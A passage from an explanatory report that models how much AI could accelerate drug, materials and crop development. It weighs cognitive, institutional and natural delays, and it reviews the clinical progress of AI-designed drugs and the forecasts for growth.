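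| a | Acceleration factor for cognitive work | 1 today, 100 with powerful AI |
| I | Institutional and logistical time, including enrolment | 70 months |
| r | Factor by which reform, extra capacity or automation divides that time | 1 today |
| N | Natural delay | 30 months |

The 120-month total matches the median time from the first trial to approval. The split is only an illustration, but 30 months of delay imposed by nature is within the range estimated earlier for an ordinary drug, 10 to 34% of the total. The next table also uses the ends of that range, 12 and 41 months, keeping cognitive work at 20 months and counting the rest as institutional delay.

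| What changes | Speedup if N is 12 months | Speedup if N is 30 months | Speedup if N is 41 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does cognitive work 100 times as fast | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Institutional time also falls to a fifth | 4.0 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Institutional time disappears | 9.8 | 4.0 | 2.9 |

In the first row, AI saves 19.8 months regardless of how much of the remaining time is natural. Reformers could save as much without AI by cutting the 70 months of institutional time by 28%. The natural share affects the forecast only once institutions get faster, but its effect is then large.

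The result is more sensitive to the amount of cognitive work, which nobody has measured well for drugs. If cognitive work took 40 months and institutional delays took 50, the same AI would make development 1.5 times as fast. The boundary between cognitive and institutional time is also blurred. Teslo notes that AI can already help companies draft submissions, choose hospitals and match patients to trials, which would shorten time the formula counts as institutional.

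Measuring from the first trial also leaves out the stage where AI seems to help most. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* reports that, in a survey of 80 drug industry leaders and insiders by the investment bank TD Cowen, AI was found to be cutting the time and cost of work before human trials by as much as 70%. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) says drug development can take up to 15 years. If five of those years come before the first trial and AI cuts them by the full 70%, that saving alone makes the whole project 1.3 times as fast. Adding the 19.8 months saved on cognitive work after the first trial begins raises the speedup to 1.5, even if institutions stay the same.

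Natural time sets a ceiling on how much faster a project can go. If everything else took no time at all, the speedup would be the total time divided by the natural time. For the seven cases, that gives:

| Case | Ceiling with the high estimate of natural time | Ceiling with the low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| University laboratory project | 3.6 times | 12 times |
| Ordinary new drug | 2.9 times | 10 times |
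| Osteoporosis fracture trial | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Moderna's Covid-19 vaccine | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| First human dose in the United States | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Alloy 617 | 3.9 times | 7.8 times |
| Genetically modified crop | 1.7 times | 4.1 times |

Only two of the cases could reach the tenfold acceleration that Amodei expects for biology, and only under the low estimate. But the ceilings apply to a single project. Amodei's forecast relies mainly on running many projects at once, which can multiply the number of new drugs even if each one takes almost as long as before.

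### How AI-designed drugs have done so far

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Three candidates have reached phase 3 or gone beyond it:

| Drug | What the developers used AI for | Stage in late 2026 | Next result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zasocitinib, for psoriasis | Machine learning and physics simulations to assess more than 13,000 compounds | FDA review | Decision due in mid-March 2027 |
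| GB-0895, for severe asthma | Improving an antibody | Two phase 3 trials, each planned for 786 people | Late 2028 to early 2029 |
| Rentosertib, for a lung-scarring disease | Finding the target in the body and designing the molecule | Phase 3, with about 320 patients | October 2029 |

People disagree about whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug. The head of research at Nimbus, the company that discovered it, would not call it the first AI drug to win approval.

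Rentosertib has the best claim to the label, and it isn't moving through phase 3 unusually fast. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that it had treated the trial's first patient. Each patient takes the drug or a placebo for a year, but the main results aren't due for about 37 months, which leaves about two-thirds of the time for enrolment and other work. If enrolment takes 25 months, each of the 47 Chinese hospitals will need to find only about one patient every four months. In an earlier trial of 71 patients, those on the highest dose had better lung capacity after just 12 weeks, but a regulator will want to know whether the benefit lasts.

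GB-0895 faces a similar wait. Its developer, Generate Biomedicines, treated the first phase 3 patient in January 2026 and expects to finish enrolling in the first half of 2028.

There is better evidence that AI raises success rates early in development. Roland reports that in the latest three years of IQVIA's data, 75% of AI-enabled programmes at small companies succeeded in phase 1, a substantially higher rate than for similar programmes without AI. In phase 2 the two groups did about equally well, and too few drugs have finished phase 3 to compare. Roland finds the phase 2 result encouraging, because if AI had merely pushed weak drugs through phase 1, more of them should have failed in phase 2.

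The finding needs some caution because IQVIA included only programmes it had verified as using AI, which left a small sample. The advantage also depends heavily on the comparison group, since the FDA estimates that about 70% of all drugs get through phase 1.

The gain may have stopped at phase 1 because most of the programmes used AI to design a molecule for a target that biologists already knew. A well-designed molecule is less likely to be poisonous or to break down too soon, and those problems tend to appear in phase 1. In phase 2, companies often learn that the target had little to do with the disease, which a better molecule can't fix. Using AI to find better targets might help more in phase 2, but fewer companies have tried it.

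According to Bilodeau, a drug for the nerve disease ALS that Verge Genomics found with AI never got past an early trial. Axios reports that some investors think the overall failure rate could stay near 90% because, before trials begin, developers still learn too little about how people differ.

### Fewer failed rounds

The formula follows one successful drug, so it misses the time companies lose on drugs that fail. Consider a small company that can afford to test only one drug at a time, and suppose a failure takes five years and a success takes ten. If p is each drug's chance of success, the average time to the first success is:

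Average time = 5 × (1 − p)/p + 10

With a 10% chance of success, the company can expect nine failures before its first success, for a total of 55 years. With a 30% chance, it can expect 2.3 failures and a total of about 22 years. Better candidates would therefore make this company 2.5 times as fast, even if each trial took just as long.

A threefold improvement is ambitious but has some precedent. *AI Versus Eroom's Law*, from the newsletter The Century of Biology, reports that drugs whose mechanism has support from human genetics are two to three times as likely to succeed as others. The newsletter's author invests in early-stage biotechnology companies and so has a financial interest in better discovery methods.

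A large company would gain less time, because it can test many drugs at once. With ten candidates in trials together, the chance that at least one succeeds rises from 65% to 97%. The company would have more drugs to sell and waste less money, but its first drug would arrive at about the same time.

Better tools have also failed to raise research output before. The newsletter The Century of Biology cites Jack Scannell's finding that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research spending had halved about every nine years since 1950. This trend is called Eroom's law, after Moore's law of ever cheaper computing, with "Moore" spelled backwards. DNA sequencing became vastly cheaper over part of that period, but the number of new drugs approved each year still hovers around 50. The newsletter accepts that rising trial costs are the main cause.

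### AI and surrogate endpoints

AI could also shorten the delays imposed by nature. Teslo suggests using it to look for promising biological markers, combine data from many trials and work out which early changes lead to the outcomes patients care about. Amodei hopes that more accurate cell and animal models will let companies learn more before human trials, so they need fewer rounds of testing in people.

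In the 120-month example, halving natural time to 15 months would raise the speedup from 1.2 to 1.4 if institutions didn't change. If institutional time had already fallen to a fifth, the speedup would rise from 2.7 to 4.1. Better surrogates therefore raise the speedup most when other delays are short.

AI can't validate a surrogate without data on the outcomes the surrogate is supposed to predict, so it can't yet help much with slow diseases that have few completed trials. AI might have analysed the SABRE team's records in weeks, but companies would still have had to share them, and the FDA would have had to accept the conclusion. The fluoride trial is also a warning against trusting patterns in old data, because fluoride improved the marker without preventing fractures.

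### Longer queues

The 120-month figure is also based on the assumption that a new drug would face the same queues as today's drugs. Amodei warned in the interview that AI would speed up drug discovery so much that the approval pipeline "will get jammed up". Tomašev and colleagues expect a similar problem in laboratories. If ideas became easier to produce, the backlog would move to the experiments needed to test them, unless someone paid for more equipment and staff.

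A standard model of queues shows how quickly a small increase can cause trouble. If applications arrive at random, the time each one takes to review also varies at random, and one team handles them in turn, then:

Average wait, including the review = 1 ÷ (μ − λ)

Here μ is the number of applications the team can review in a month and λ is the number that arrive. If the team can review 10 a month and receives 9, an application takes one month on average. If 10% more arrive, or 9.9 a month, the average rises to ten months. TD Cowen's survey suggests that the number of new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years.

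Real regulators have deadlines and can hire, so the FDA is unlikely to follow this curve. AI could also help each reviewer get through more work. If the team could handle 12 a month and 9.9 arrived, each would take about two weeks. Roland reports that the FDA is modernising its use of AI and that Japan's drug regulator has published a plan for its own use of AI.

A shortage of money for late-stage trials may limit drug approvals before a shortage of reviewers does. The Century of Biology notes that only a limited number of companies can run large trials, and each can take on only so many drugs. The head of Formation Bio, which develops other companies' drugs, recalls offering a promising candidate to a drug maker that said it already had more good drugs than it could afford to develop. The newsletter asks whether approvals could rise from 50 a year to 500 if trials cost a tenth as much and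 new surrogate endpoints made many of them five times as fast.

Tomašev and colleagues also worry that AI will produce treatments for ever narrower groups of patients, which would split the pool of volunteers and slow enrolment. If a drug suits only a tenth of patients, each hospital will find a tenth as many candidates, so the trial will take longer unless it also needs no more than a tenth as many people. So far, narrowly targeted cancer drugs have spent less time in trials than others, as described earlier, but that advantage could shrink if hundreds of such drugs compete for the same volunteers.

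### What the forecasts need to assume

The 120 months in the example are ten years, so each speedup is also the number of development rounds that fit into a decade. Powerful AI with today's institutions allows 1.2 rounds. Amodei's "few tries" would require at least three rounds per decade, so each could take no more than 40 months. Since natural time takes up 30 of those months, institutional time would have to fall to about a seventh of its present length.

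Amodei's figure of one year for each drug is even more demanding. It equals the low estimate of natural time for an ordinary drug, which leaves no time for enrolment, analysis or review. It could be realistic for a drug that works quickly and has an unusually large effect, but is a poor assumption for medicine in general.

A forecast of rapid progress may be right about the number of new drugs but wrong about when they arrive. Suppose that from January 2027 AI supplied ten times as many good drug candidates, and there were enough hospitals and volunteers to test them all. If institutional time stayed as it is today, the first of these drugs would reach patients in 2035, and about ten times as many drugs as today would follow each year. If institutional time fell to a fifth of its current length, the first would arrive in 2030. In both cases, health would improve only years after the discoveries.

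Economists who model growth face the same problem if they treat research as one activity that AI speeds up. In the interview, Amodei guessed that AI might bring economic growth of 10 to 20% a year. A simple model shows what that would require if all growth came from projects like the 120-month example. Suppose each round of research raises output by 20% and the next round builds on it:

Annual growth = 1.2^(12/T) − 1

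| Assumption | T in months | Annual growth |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 120 | 1.8% |
| Cognitive work 100 times as fast | 100.2 | 2.2% |
| Institutional time also falls to a fifth | 44.2 | 5.1% |
| No institutional time | 30.2 | 7.5% |
| No institutional time, and natural time of 12 months | 12.2 | 19.6% |

With 30 months of natural time, growth can't exceed about 7.6% a year, even with infinitely capable AI and no institutional delays. Amodei's range is possible only if natural time also falls or each round achieves more. If AI tripled the number of equally valuable advances in each round, growth would reach 6.8% with today's institutions, but the trials would need three times as many hospitals and volunteers.

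The model is much too pessimistic for the economy as a whole, since a software company doesn't have to wait for patients or creep tests. It also ends when a product wins approval, so it leaves out the delay in getting the product to everyone who needs it. Amodei notes that health workers are still trying to eliminate polio in the most remote places, decades after the first vaccine.

For medicine, materials and crops, natural time is easier to forecast than institutional time. Natural time changes slowly, as researchers develop better methods or collect enough evidence for a new surrogate. Institutional time depends on laws and budgets, so it can stay the same for 20 years and then fall within months, as it did in 2020. It also differs between countries. If one country cut institutional time to a fifth and another changed nothing, the first would finish developing the same drug 56 months sooner.

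A forecaster who thinks reform is as likely as not might average 100 months without it and 44 months with it to get 72, which would be wrong by more than two years whether or not the reform happened. It would be more useful to give both dates, name the reform that accounts for the difference, and revise the odds when a legislature or regulator acts.
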